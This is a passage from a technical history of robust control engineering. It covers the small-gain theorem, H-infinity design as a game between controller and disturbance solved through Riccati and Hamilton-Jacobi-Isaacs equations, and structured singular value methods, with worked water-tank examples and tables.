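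Even with a perfect model, the designer cannot always make the weighted peak as small as desired. Some plants first move in the wrong direction when the input changes, which corresponds to a zero of the plant's transfer function at a positive number s₀. With one such zero, the lowest weighted peak any controller can achieve is |W(s₀)|. For the weight W(s) = k/(s + k), which emphasises frequencies below k, this equals k/(s₀ + k). Feedback can then reduce the peak from 1 to 0.09 if s₀ is ten times k, but only to 0.5 if s₀ equals k.

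Zames also proved that the lowest guaranteed sensitivity never improves as the ball of plants grows. Once the ball is large enough to include a plant that does not respond to the input, feedback offers no guaranteed benefit. These results made precise the intuition that a designer who knows less about the plant can achieve less. Zames also warned that controllers optimised only against disturbances are very sensitive to plant errors, so they are practical only with an accurate model. The paper solved simple cases by hand, and general computational methods came later in the 1980s.

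### The small-gain theorem

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) proved that a feedback loop with an open-loop gain below one keeps its signals bounded. This result connects worst-case gain to model error. According to Safonov and Fan, most control theorists regarded it as a curiosity for specialists in nonlinear systems until Safonov and Athans applied it to stability margins in 1976.

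Let the plant model and its controller form a stable loop with worst-case gain g from w to z. A second stable system, Δ, takes z as its input and has a worst-case gain of δ. Its output adds to an outside disturbance w₀:

w = Δz + w₀

The theorem states that the whole loop is stable if gδ < 1. The proof follows the energy once around the loop, starting from rest:

‖z‖ ≤ g‖w‖ ≤ g(δ‖z‖ + ‖w₀‖)

Collecting the terms in ‖z‖ gives

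‖z‖ ≤ g‖w₀‖ / (1 − gδ)

so a disturbance of finite energy produces an output of finite energy.

Moving gδ‖z‖ to the left side is valid only if ‖z‖ is finite, which the proof has to establish. Counting only the energy up to some time T avoids this circularity, because that energy is always finite. The gain bounds still hold for these shortened signals, because neither system responds to future inputs. The resulting bound does not depend on T, so it also holds for the whole run.

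The proof uses only the stability and gain of Δ, so Δ may be nonlinear and may change over time. The final inequality also shows that stability does not guarantee good performance. With g = 1.41 and δ = 0.5, the loop is stable, but the bound on its gain rises from 1.41 to 4.83.

The condition gδ < 1 is often stricter than necessary for a single known Δ, and Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) note that many stable loops do not meet it. But the condition is exact for a whole set of errors, which Doyle considers the main contribution of robust control to the older theorem. If the set contains every stable Δ with a gain of up to 1/g, one of them destabilises the loop by returning the signal at the frequency where the loop amplifies most, with the phase that reinforces it.

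### Model error as a disturbance

To apply the theorem, the designer rewrites the difference between the real plant and the model as a disturbance. Suppose the real water tank follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + m u(t) + w₀(t)

while the model assumes a = 1 and m = 1. The same equation can be written as

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with w = (a − 1)x + (m − 1)u + w₀

The plant is now the model, and the errors have moved into w. Since z consists of x and u, the first two terms of w are the output of a system Δ that acts on z. Its gain is

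δ = √((a − 1)² + (m − 1)²)

LQR gives the tank a worst-case gain of 1.90, so the theorem guarantees stability for every δ below 1/1.90 = 0.53. The controller u = −x has a worst-case gain of 1.41, so its guarantee covers every δ below 0.71. The following plants show how these guarantees compare with actual stability.

| a | m | Size of error δ | LQR, u = −0.62x | u = −x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 | stable | stable |
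| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | unstable | stable |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | unstable | on the edge |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.50 | stable | unstable |

Both limits are exact for the tank, meaning that some combination of errors at each limit brings the loop to the edge of instability. The most dangerous combination is a level that grows by itself and a pump that is too weak. The last row shows that LQR tolerates a stronger pump than u = −x does, even though LQR has the higher worst-case gain.

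In general, if a controller keeps the worst-case gain below γ, the loop stays stable for every Δ that is stable, has a gain below 1/γ and enters the plant through the same channel as w. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

A small but unstable Δ can defeat the guarantee. Suppose an unmodeled process adds an inflow w to the tank that grows by 10 per cent per step and takes in 1 per cent of the pump input:

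w(t+1) = 1.1 w(t) + 0.01 u(t)

The frequency response of this process never exceeds 0.1, far below the limit of 0.71, but the tank under u = −x is unstable and its level grows by about 9 per cent per step. Zames showed that frequency-response measurements of limited accuracy can never rule out an additional unstable mode, because its effect on the data can be arbitrarily small. The designer has to use knowledge of how the plant works inside to rule it out.

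The condition on the gain requires a bound on the error, which the designer must get from experiments, tolerances or physical reasoning. If the real error exceeds the bound, the theorem no longer guarantees stability, although the loop may remain stable.

A controller can suppress the modeled disturbance well and still be fragile to an error that enters through a different channel, as Doyle's plant shows. The modeled noise w enters both state equations, but an error in m adds (m − 1)u only to the second. With q = σ = 1000, the gain to u from a disturbance in the second equation alone is 1,135, so the theorem permits an error in m of 1/1,135, or 0.09 per cent, which matches the upper limit of 1.0009. The worst-case gain from w to u is only about 18, and using it instead would wrongly give a tolerance of 1/18, or 5.6 per cent.

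### Frequency weights

Bounding Δ by a single number assumes the model is equally inaccurate at all frequencies, which is rarely true. The earlier motor, for example, has an unmodeled delay of up to 0.1 seconds. A delay of τ seconds causes a relative error of magnitude |e^(−jωτ) − 1| in the motor's response. The designer chooses a weight W(jω) whose magnitude is at least as large as this error at each frequency and writes the relative error as WΔ, where Δ has a gain of at most 1.

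The stability condition then applies at each frequency separately. Let T = L/(1 + L), which is, up to sign, the response of the control input to a disturbance at the plant input. If the relative error is at most r, the loop stays stable as long as |T| < 1/r, as derived in MIT's lecture. With a weight, the condition becomes |W(jω) T(jω)| < 1.

| Frequency, radians per second | Largest error from the delay | Limit on the size of T |
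|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 31.4 and above | 200% | 0.5 |

Without the weight, the designer would have to assume an error of 200 per cent at every frequency and keep |T| below 0.5 even for slow signals. That would rule out good control, because S + T = 1, so a controller that suppresses disturbances almost completely at some frequency, with S near 0, must have T near 1 there. The weight allows T to be near 1 at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and forces the controller to react weakly at high frequencies, where the model is inaccurate.

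Designers weight disturbances in the same way. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a disturbance as the output of a filter whose input is any signal of bounded energy. If the filter passes mainly low frequencies, the controller has to guard against slow disturbances, such as a long steady inflow, and can largely ignore fast ones. In *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, Zames and Francis (1983) measured both the effect of disturbances and the tolerance to plant errors in this weighted form.

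The designer uses weights to specify where the model is inaccurate or where disturbances occur, and the guarantee depends on these choices. If the designer underestimates the model error at some frequency, the real plant can fall outside the set that the guarantee covers, while overestimating the error reduces performance. In Doyle's account, robust stability was the main motive for H-infinity methods, and the worst-case treatment of disturbances was a compromise on performance that allowed one norm to be used for both disturbances and model errors.

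## H-infinity design as a game between controller and disturbance, 1988 to the 1990s

Zames had posed the H-infinity problem in terms of frequency response, and the first general solutions, which also used frequency response, were laborious. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, recall that the standard method of 1984 needed several Riccati equations of growing size and tended to produce controllers with many states. Their own solution, announced without proofs in 1988, needs two Riccati equations of the plant's size, and its controller has no more states than the plant. Equations of this kind were already familiar from the theory of zero-sum games, and this connection brought the worst-case research of the 1960s back into use.

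### A gain bound as a price on energy

The designer wants ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every disturbance of finite energy, with the plant starting at rest. Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

Σ ( |z(t)|² − γ²|w(t)|² ) ≤ 0

The sum on the left, the energy of z minus γ² times the energy of w, is the opponent's payoff in a zero-sum game. The opponent chooses the disturbance w to make the payoff large, and the designer chooses the controller to keep it small. The opponent can always get zero by choosing no disturbance, so the bound holds exactly when no disturbance gives a higher payoff.

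In a linear loop that starts from rest, the opponent's best payoff is either zero or infinite. If some disturbance yields a payoff of 1, scaling it up tenfold yields 100, and its size has no limit. The designer therefore looks for a penalty γ² on disturbance energy at which no disturbance yields a positive payoff, and then for the lowest such penalty.

### Solving the game by completing the square

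The water tank, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with |z|² = x² + u², is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that from level x the rest of the game is worth Px² to the opponent, for some number P still to be found. The current step and everything after it are then worth

x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)²

Completing the square, first in w and then in u, turns this into

Px² + s(u + Kx)² − (γ² − P)(w − ŵ)²

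where ŵ = P(x + u)/(γ² − P) and s = 1 + γ²P/(γ² − P). The two expressions agree for all x, u and w if

P = 1 + P/(1 + cP) and K = P/(1 + cP), with c = 1 − 1/γ²

The equation for P is the Riccati equation of the game. For the tank it is an ordinary quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

P = (1 + √(1 + 4/c))/2

The designer chooses u = −Kx, which makes the first square zero. If P < γ², the second square enters with a minus sign, so the opponent's best choice is w = ŵ, which makes that square zero too. This pair is a saddle point. Unlike the one-step tank with a per-step limit, which had no saddle point near the target, this game has one from every level because the penalty on energy makes the payoff concave in w.

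The guarantee follows by adding up the identity over a run of T steps. With u = −Kx, the terms in P cancel except at the two ends:

Σ ( |z|² − γ²w² ) = Px(0)² − Px(T)² − (γ² − P) Σ (w − ŵ)²

If the system starts from rest, x(0) = 0 and the right side cannot be positive for any disturbance, whether or not an intelligent opponent chooses it. With no disturbance, the same line bounds the total cost from level x(0) by Px(0)², so the level must decay to zero.

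The argument carries over to the general plant x(t+1) = Ax + Bu + Cw with |z|² = xᵀQx + uᵀRu:

P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A, with Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²CCᵀ)P

u = −R⁻¹BᵀPΛ⁻¹A x

The condition P < γ² becomes the requirement that γ²I − CᵀPC be positive definite. For very large γ, the equation again reduces to the LQR equation. Unlike the LQR gain, the H-infinity gain depends on C, so the designer must specify where disturbances enter the plant.

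### Three designs for one tank

Any γ above the minimum gives a controller, so the designer can choose from a family of them. The table shows LQR (the limit as γ goes to infinity), a design at γ = 2, and the limit as γ falls to the minimum, √2.

| | LQR | γ = 2 | γ → √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gain K | 0.618 | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Worst-case gain | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Average cost under white noise | 1.62 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
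| Stable up to this pump strength (nominal 1) | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2.00 |
| Stable up to this coefficient of x (nominal 1) | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

Going from LQR to the design at γ = 2 lowers the worst-case gain by 13 per cent and raises the average cost by only 3 per cent. Going on to the limit lowers the gain by a further 15 per cent but raises the average cost by 20 per cent. The worst-case gain of the design at γ = 2 is also well below its bound.

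The last two rows change in opposite directions, as in the earlier comparison of LQR with u = −x, because a larger K lowers the limit on the pump strength, 2/K, and raises the limit on the coefficient of x, 1 + K. The design at γ = 2 has a K between those of the other two designs, so both of its limits also fall between theirs.

### Why the game has no finite value below √2

Running the recursion for P backwards from the end of a run also shows where a low price fails. With one step left, there is no later cost to reduce, so the pump stays off, a level of x costs x², and P = 1. Each earlier value of P follows from P → 1 + P/(1 + cP). The table lists P, which is what a level of 1 is worth to the opponent.

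| Steps left | γ² = 4 | γ² = 2 | γ² = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.98 | infinite |
| no end | 1.76 | 2.00 | infinite |

With a penalty of 1.9 on the squared inflow, a level of 1 with three steps left is worth slightly more than 1.9 to the opponent. One step earlier, the opponent can create that level with an inflow of 1, which incurs a penalty of only 1.9. The net gain grows with the square of the inflow, so it has no upper limit. The designer cannot prevent this because the pump has to act before the inflow arrives. With a penalty of 2, the value of a level of 1 rises towards 2 as the number of steps increases but never exceeds it. The boundary is therefore √2, the square root of that penalty.

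A positive solution to the Riccati equation does not guarantee that the controller meets the bound γ. At γ² = 1.67, the formula still returns a positive number, P = 2.16, and a gain K = 1.16. That controller has a worst-case gain of 1.82, well above the required 1.29. Only the side condition P < γ² rules this solution out, so a designer or program that solves the equation has to check it separately.

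No general formula exists for the smallest γ, so designers search for it by trying a value, testing the conditions, and raising or lowering the value. Doyle and colleagues use a similar test for the worst-case gain of a finished loop. The gain is below γ exactly when a certain matrix, with twice as many rows as the loop has states, has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. For the loop ẋ = −x + w with z = x, those eigenvalues are ±√(1 − 1/γ²). They are real and nonzero for γ above 1 and imaginary for γ below 1, so the worst-case gain is 1.

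A saddle point can be hard to reach even when it exists. Suppose the two players of the tank game know P and take turns at a given level, each giving the best reply to the other's last move. Every round then multiplies their distance from the saddle point by 1/(γ² − 2). At γ = 2 the distance halves. For γ between 1.41 and 1.73 it grows, even though the saddle point exists and can be found directly by solving the Riccati equation. This is a milder form of the cycling in the one-step tank game, and it affects the most robust designs in particular. Researchers returned to such difficulties from 2019 on, when they trained both players of linear games by gradient steps.

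### Başar's derivation

Tamer Başar published the step-by-step approach in 1989. According to Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, he solved the game by dynamic programming over both finite and infinite horizons, and so reconciled H-infinity control with the older theory of dynamic games. In this game, the controller is the leader and the disturbance is the follower. In the same year, *Discrete time H∞ control* (1989) used linear quadratic games to describe all controllers that meet the bound in discrete time. It dealt mainly with finite horizons and time-varying plants, which frequency-response descriptions do not fit well.

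Başar and Pierre Bernhard based a textbook on this game, *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. The publisher's description of the second edition (1995) calls the game framework the most natural of the time-domain approaches because the original problem is itself a min-max problem. This claim is fair for the derivation, but it does not answer Mannini and Rawlings's objection to measuring disturbances by their total energy.

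The game solution also made clear that the guarantee assumes the system starts at rest. From another starting level, the identity above gives ‖z‖² ≤ γ²‖w‖² + Px(0)², a weaker bound. In *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings trace the study of this gap to Başar's 1989 paper on the optimality of nonlinear controllers in short runs and his 1992 work with Garry Didinsky, which divided the starting states into two regions.

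### When the controller sees only noisy measurements

Most of the difficulty that the 1989 paper resolved lies in partial measurements. The opponent now chooses both the disturbance w and the sensor noise v in y = Mx + v, and pays γ² per unit of energy for either. Doyle and colleagues work in continuous time, with ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw. If the units of u and v are such that both have weight one, the two Riccati equations are

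AᵀX + XA + Q + X(γ⁻²CCᵀ − BBᵀ)X = 0

AY + YAᵀ + CCᵀ + Y(γ⁻²Q − MᵀM)Y = 0

The first equation comes from the control problem with the full state measured, and the second comes from the estimation problem. A stabilizing controller with a worst-case gain below γ exists if and only if three conditions hold: the first equation has a stabilizing solution X that is positive semidefinite, the second has such a solution Y, and the spectral radius of XY, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below γ².

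X must have no negative eigenvalues, because otherwise the controller u = −BᵀXx can keep the peak of the frequency response below γ while the loop is unstable. A robustly stabilizing controller must both meet the bound and stabilize the plant.

The third condition has no counterpart in LQG. A reading of it that Doyle and colleagues adapt from the statistician Peter Whittle explains it well. At any moment, the opponent's earnings have a future part and a past part. From state x, the future is worth xᵀXx. The past limits which x is plausible. The filter has a best estimate x̂ from the measurements, and a state that differs from it could have come about only through extra disturbance or noise, which costs the opponent γ²(x − x̂)ᵀY⁻¹(x − x̂). With a single state, the opponent therefore looks for the x that maximises

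Xx² − γ²(x − x̂)²/Y

If XY < γ², the maximum is at x = x̂/(1 − XY/γ²). The controller acts as if this value, which is worse than the estimate x̂, were the true state. If XY > γ², a large estimation error takes so little disturbance energy, and a bad state degrades performance so much, that the expression has no maximum.

For a continuous-time version of the tank, ẋ = u + w with y = x + v, both equations reduce to 1 − (1 − γ⁻²)X² = 0. They have the solution X = Y = 1/√(1 − γ⁻²) for every γ above 1. The third condition, the coupling condition, is stricter and requires γ above 1.41. Doyle and colleagues expect that the coupling condition will usually fail first as γ falls.

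The controller itself resembles LQG:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + Cŵ + ZYMᵀ(y − Mx̂), with u = −BᵀXx̂

Here ŵ = γ⁻²CᵀXx̂ is the worst disturbance for the estimated state, and Z = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹. This filter's x̂ already includes the shift towards the alarming state. A Kalman filter models the disturbance as averaging zero, whereas this filter models it as pushing in the harmful direction. The filter also depends on what the designer wants to control, since the weight Q appears in the equation for Y. In LQG, the same state estimate is used for every cost function.

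| Design for the continuous-time tank | Filter gain ZY | Worst-case gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| γ = 2 | 1.73 | 1.84 | 2.38 |
| γ = 1.5 | 6.71 | 1.50 | 7.12 |
| γ → 1.41 | grows without limit | 1.41 | grows without limit |

The average cost assumes white noise of unit intensity in both the inflow and the sensor. Robustness raises this cost much more than it does when the level is measured exactly. As γ approaches its smallest feasible value, the filter reacts faster and faster, until the controller becomes u = −1.41y and passes every sensor fluctuation directly to the pump. This controller is optimal by the worst-case measure but useless against white sensor noise. A designer therefore has good reason to choose a γ well above the smallest feasible value, though the theory does not specify how far above.

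### Many controllers, and the one that is also risk-averse

Above the smallest γ, many controllers meet the bound. The continuous-time version of completing the square shows which ones. For a run that starts and ends at rest, Doyle and colleagues obtain

‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² = ‖u + BᵀXx‖² − γ²‖w − ŵ‖²

where ŵ = γ⁻²CᵀXx is now the worst disturbance for the true state. Suppose the controller can see both x and w. It may then add any correction to the recommended input −BᵀXx, provided that the correction is the output of a stable system with a gain below γ whose input is w − ŵ. The right side then stays negative and the bound holds. Every controller that meets the bound has this form, and a similar description covers the case of noisy measurements. Setting the correction to zero gives the so-called central controller, the one in the formulas above. As γ grows, it turns into the LQG controller.

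The central controller has a second justification, which does not involve an opponent. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that among all controllers that meet the bound it maximises an entropy integral, a measure taken over all frequencies of how far the loop's gain stays below γ. They also showed that it is the optimal risk-sensitive controller for long runs, the kind that Jacobson had derived in 1973 for fully measured plants. Their companion paper, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), sets out the risk-sensitive criterion for Gaussian noise of unit variance. With ρ for the degree of risk aversion, it is

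(2/(ρT)) log E[ exp( ½ρ Σ|z|² ) ], for a run of T steps

The correspondence is ρ = 1/γ², so for the discrete-time tank with the level measured, the γ = 2 design is the best controller for a designer with ρ = 0.25 when the disturbance is only white noise. It scores 2.32 per step by this criterion, and LQR scores 2.62. As in the one-step tank, the criterion becomes infinite for every controller once ρ reaches 0.5, which corresponds to γ = √2.

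The equivalence does not make the choice of γ less arbitrary, since few engineers could state their degree of risk aversion. It also holds only for the central controller and assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

### Nonlinear plants and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

A nonlinear plant has no frequency response in the usual sense, but the ratio of energies still makes sense, and so does the game. Van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, considers plants of the form

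ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w, with |z|² = |h(x)|² + |u|²

The quadratic xᵀXx gives way to an unknown function V(x), which is zero at the target and nowhere negative. Let V′ be the row of its partial derivatives. If V satisfies

V′f + ½V′(γ⁻²kkᵀ − ggᵀ)V′ᵀ + ½|h|² = 0

then the controller u = −gᵀV′ᵀ keeps the worst-case gain at or below γ. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, and the proof is again completion of the square. For a linear plant with V = ½xᵀXx it reduces to the Riccati equation for X. An inequality is enough for the guarantee: if the left side is zero or negative everywhere, the same controller still meets the bound. Asymptotic stability needs a further assumption, roughly that the state cannot stay away from the target without showing up in z.

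The equation is hard to solve mainly because its unknown is a function of the whole state. For a linear plant with six states, X consists of 21 different numbers. A nonlinear plant with six states requires V at every point of a six-dimensional space, and a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10¹² points. Each additional state multiplies that number by 100. This growth, called the curse of dimensionality, rules out grids for most machines of practical interest.

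A solution may also fail to exist away from the target. Van der Schaft gives the example ẋ = u + xw with |z|² = x² + u², in which the disturbance acts more strongly the further the state is from zero. The equation becomes

(V′)² (1 − x²/γ²) = x²

and has a solution only for |x| < γ:

V = γ² − γ²√(1 − x²/γ²), with u = −x/√(1 − x²/γ²)

As |x| approaches γ, the required control input becomes infinite. Beyond that point, the game penalises a disturbance less than the input needed to cancel it. Linearising the plant at x = 0 hides this limit because the disturbance drops out of the linear model, which then appears to allow any γ, however small. But with γ = 0.1, the nonlinear guarantee covers only states within 0.1 of the target.

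The linear solution is still useful near the target. Van der Schaft proved that if the H-infinity problem for the linearised plant has a solution at some γ, the nonlinear equation has a solution in a neighbourhood of the target. The theorem does not give the neighbourhood's size. In the example, the guarantee for the linear controller u = −x holds for |x| < 0.71γ, so the nonlinear controller enlarges the region by about 40 per cent. For plants with noisy measurements, van der Schaft obtained only a local result and left the full problem open.

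Van der Schaft also described ways to approximate V. One method expands V in powers of x, starting from the Riccati solution, and computes each higher-order term from the lower ones. Another starts with any controller that meets the bound, computes its V, derives a better controller from that V, and repeats. If every V is smooth, V never increases from one iteration to the next. In the discrete-time tank at γ = 2, this second method, started from LQR, gives P = 1.92 for the first controller and 1.762 for the second, compared with an optimum of 1.758. Reinforcement learning also alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, but uses data in place of the equations.

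Later researchers have mostly looked for approximations that need less computation. *Robust feedback control of nonlinear PDEs by numerical approximation of high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations* (2019) represents V as a high-degree polynomial, which reduces the curse of dimensionality but does not remove it. *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) builds nonlinear controllers from Riccati equations with state-dependent coefficients, which keeps the computation close to that of the linear case.

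*Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* (2024) bounds how much an approximate V weakens the guarantee for one method. If the approximation error is of size ε, and ε is small enough, the worst-case gain rises from γ by at most an amount proportional to ε. But the bound discounts energies over time, so, as with discounted rewards, it does not by itself rule out an unstable loop.

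## How control engineers limited conservatism, from 1982 on

An H-infinity design can lose performance needlessly for two reasons. Its set of model errors may contain plants that cannot exist, and the disturbance it guards against may rarely occur. The MIT course text *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* still warns that worst-case certificates often understate a system's true performance. From the early 1980s, control engineers worked on both problems, which required different mathematics.

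### Errors that cannot occur

The small-gain theorem looks only at the size of the model error. Engineers usually know more than that. Suppose that in the water tank

x(t+1) = a x(t) + m u(t)

the coefficient a lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1.8, and the pump strength m between 0.9 and 1.1. Under u = −x the level follows x(t+1) = (a − m) x(t). Since a − m always lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the loop is stable for every allowed tank.

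The small-gain test nevertheless rejects this loop. To apply it, write a = 1 + 0.8δ₁ and m = 1 + 0.1δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Each error takes in one signal (0.8x for the first, 0.1u for the second) and adds its output to the level. Apart from a one-step delay, which does not change sizes, the response from the two error outputs back to the two error inputs is the matrix

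M = [ 0.8  0.8 ; −0.1  −0.1 ]

Its largest singular value is 1.14. The theorem therefore guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 1/1.14 = 0.88, but the allowed errors go up to 1.

The test fails because it treats the error as an arbitrary 2-by-2 matrix Δ. The actual Δ is diagonal, with entries δ₁ and δ₂. Nonzero off-diagonal entries would let the level drive the pump's error, which cannot happen here. The smallest full matrix that brings the loop to the edge of instability corresponds to a tank with a = 1.985 and m = 0.985, but the engineer has already ruled out any a above 1.8.

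John Doyle's answer, in a 1982 paper on feedback systems with structured uncertainties, was to search only among errors of the right form. Michael Safonov published a closely related stability margin in the same year. Doyle's structured singular value is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

and μ is zero if no such Δ exists. A loop is stable for every structured error of size up to 1 exactly when μ stays below 1 at all frequencies. If Δ may be any matrix, μ equals the largest singular value and the test is the small-gain test again.

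For the tank, the determinant is zero when 0.8δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ has size 1. The smallest δ₁ and δ₂ that achieve this have opposite signs and a size of 1.11 each, so μ = 0.9. The loop passes, and both ranges could be 11 per cent wider before it fails.

A controller can stabilize every allowed tank but perform poorly in some of them. In the tank with a = 1.8 and m = 0.9, deviations shrink by only 10 per cent per step, and the worst-case gain is 14.1, ten times the gain of the modeled tank. To test performance as well with Doyle's method, the engineer adds a fictitious model error that connects the performance output z to the disturbance w, and μ then measures stability and performance together. This works because H-infinity control uses the same norm for disturbances and model errors.

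### Scaling and D-K iteration

Computing μ directly means searching over all structured errors, which is NP-hard in general, so engineers instead compute an upper bound by rescaling the signals. Let D be a diagonal matrix with entries d and 1. Multiplying by D on one side and by its inverse on the other leaves a diagonal Δ unchanged, so M and DMD⁻¹ have the same μ. The largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ is an upper bound on μ for every d, but its size depends on d. In the tank example, the bound is 1.14 for d = 1, 0.92 for d = 0.5 and 0.90 for d = 0.354, where it equals μ.

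The best such bound is exact when Δ has at most three blocks and each can be any complex matrix. With more blocks, it can exceed μ. It can also be too high when the uncertain quantities are real numbers, such as masses, because it allows for complex values of δ, which describe errors with a phase shift that a mass cannot have.

Testing a finished controller is easier than designing one. The usual design method, D-K iteration, alternates between two problems that engineers can solve:

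1. Hold the scaling D fixed and design an H-infinity controller K for the rescaled plant.
2. Hold K fixed, find the best D at each frequency, and fit a stable filter through these values.

The designer repeats the two steps until the bound stops falling. Larger filters produce a larger controller, because the H-infinity step treats the filters as part of the plant.

Neither step of D-K iteration can raise the bound, except through fitting errors, but the procedure may stop far from the best pair of controller and scalings. The function f = |x + y| + 3|x − y| shows how this can happen. It is lowest at x = y = 0, but at x = y = 1 changing either variable alone increases f, so a search that alternates between them stays at f = 2. D-K iteration is not guaranteed to avoid such points, and designers commonly restart it from several initial scalings. Researchers later tried to carry out μ synthesis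 from data, without a model of the plant.

### Average cost under a worst-case bound

The structured singular value leaves the assumed disturbance as pessimistic as before. Doyle conceded that assuming noise concentrated at the loop's peak frequency "would seem misguided" if it did not let engineers treat noise and model error together. The per-step limit that Mannini and Rawlings prefer also does little to make the controller less conservative. With a constant limit, their steady-state problem reduces to a single linear matrix inequality, a convex condition that standard software can solve. In tests with up to 78 states, computing time grew roughly with the cube of the number of states.

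Around 1989 researchers began to combine the two criteria. Dennis Bernstein and Wassim Haddad kept the worst-case bound as a constraint and minimised an upper limit on the average cost. For the tank, again with a = m = 1, the table compares the standard H-infinity controller for each bound with the constant gain that has the lowest average cost among those that meet the same bound.

| Bound on the worst-case gain | H-infinity design: actual worst-case gain | H-infinity design: average cost | Best constant gain: average cost |
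|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| 1.7 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.82 |

The standard design does better than each bound requires, which raises its average cost. At a bound of 2.0, the constraint does not raise the average cost, because LQR already satisfies it.

Doyle, Zhou and colleagues (1994), in *Mixed H2 and H∞ Performance Objectives II*, let two disturbances act at once. One is white noise, w₀. The other, w₁, has bounded power and may react to the white noise but cannot anticipate it. The controller minimises

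largest value over w₁ of [ power of z − γ² × (power of w₁) ]

where power is energy per unit of time. The resulting controller also keeps the worst-case gain from w₁ to z below γ. As γ grows, w₁ becomes too expensive for the opponent to use, and the problem turns into LQG.

If the controller measures the whole state, this mixed problem has the same solution as the pure H-infinity problem. The white noise increases the value of the objective but does not change the best gain. The estimator does change, and now depends on three coupled equations. This change is useful because the pure H-infinity design for the tank with a noisy sensor lost most of its average performance through an overreacting filter. The designer can now model sensor noise as white and reserve the opponent for disturbances that might be persistent or depend on the state.

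Another approach is to have the opponent maximise regret, which is how much worse the controller performs than one that knows the disturbance in advance. *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) takes this approach. A disturbance that no controller could have handled well then counts for less, much as in Salmon's percentage criterion of 1967. In the paper's example of an active car suspension, the ordinary regret controller and a version designed for model error both reduce the vibration near 7 radians per second that occurs without control.

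### White noise as a set of signals

Mixed designs still had to combine probabilities for the noise with a worst case for the model. Fernando Paganini, then a doctoral student at Caltech, described both with sets. Statisticians test whether a recorded signal looks like white noise, for example by checking whether its value at one step is correlated with its value at the next. Paganini defined the set of allowed disturbances as all signals that pass such tests, and took the worst case over this set.

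The effect is easy to compute for the tank under LQR. The worst disturbance of bounded energy is a steady inflow, which is perfectly correlated with its own past. We can restrict the set to long disturbances that are uncorrelated with their own values one step earlier, then also two steps earlier, and so on.

| Delays at which the disturbance must be uncorrelated | Largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy |
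|---|---|
| none | 3.62 |
| 1 step | 2.17 |
| 1 and 2 steps | 1.81 |
| 1, 2 and 3 steps | 1.69 |
| all | 1.62 |

The top entry is the square of the worst-case gain, 1.90, and the bottom entry is LQR's average cost. Three tests remove nearly all of the difference between them. A real signal never has a correlation of exactly zero, so a practical set needs some tolerance, which the designer has to choose.

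Paganini (1995), in *Robust ℋ2 Performance*, applied this to plants with structured model errors. The report shows that convex conditions can test average-case performance over the whole set of plants. These conditions have the same form as the tests for worst-case performance, take the same computing effort, and are exact under the same assumptions. The subtitle, *Guaranteeing Margins for LQG Regulators*, refers to the title of Doyle's 1978 counterexample. Doyle considered the cycle of research that began with that counterexample "essentially closed", although some questions about designing controllers, as opposed to testing them, remained open.

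### A suspension and a reactor

A worst-case design can lose performance under ordinary disturbances, and experiments can partly show how much. In Rawlings and Mannini's suspension and reactor simulations, the min-max controller beat LQR in only about 30 per cent of cases.

The suspension model describes one wheel and the part of the car body above it. MathWorks explains the usual version, in which a spring, a damper and an actuator connect the two masses and another spring represents the tyre. The simulated road disturbances included single and double bumps, a step, a ramp, and slow and fast vibrations. In the reactor, the controller sets the coolant flow while the feed's concentration and temperature change. Rawlings and Mannini varied the plants and the weights Q and R as well as the disturbances.

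They also give a mean "overall performance" of 78.5 per cent for the suspension and 1.1 per cent for the reactor. The lecture defines neither the percentage nor its sign, so the means do not show which controller gained more. If positive values favour the min-max controller, its wins on the suspension must average at least 262 per cent, because they make up only 29.9 per cent of the cases. If positive values favour LQR, LQR's wins must average at least 112 per cent. The min-max controller's rare large wins make up for its frequent losses only under the first reading. The scale on the chart of results by plant reaches 1,000 per cent, which suggests that a few suspensions dominate the mean. For the reactor, gains and losses nearly cancel under either reading.

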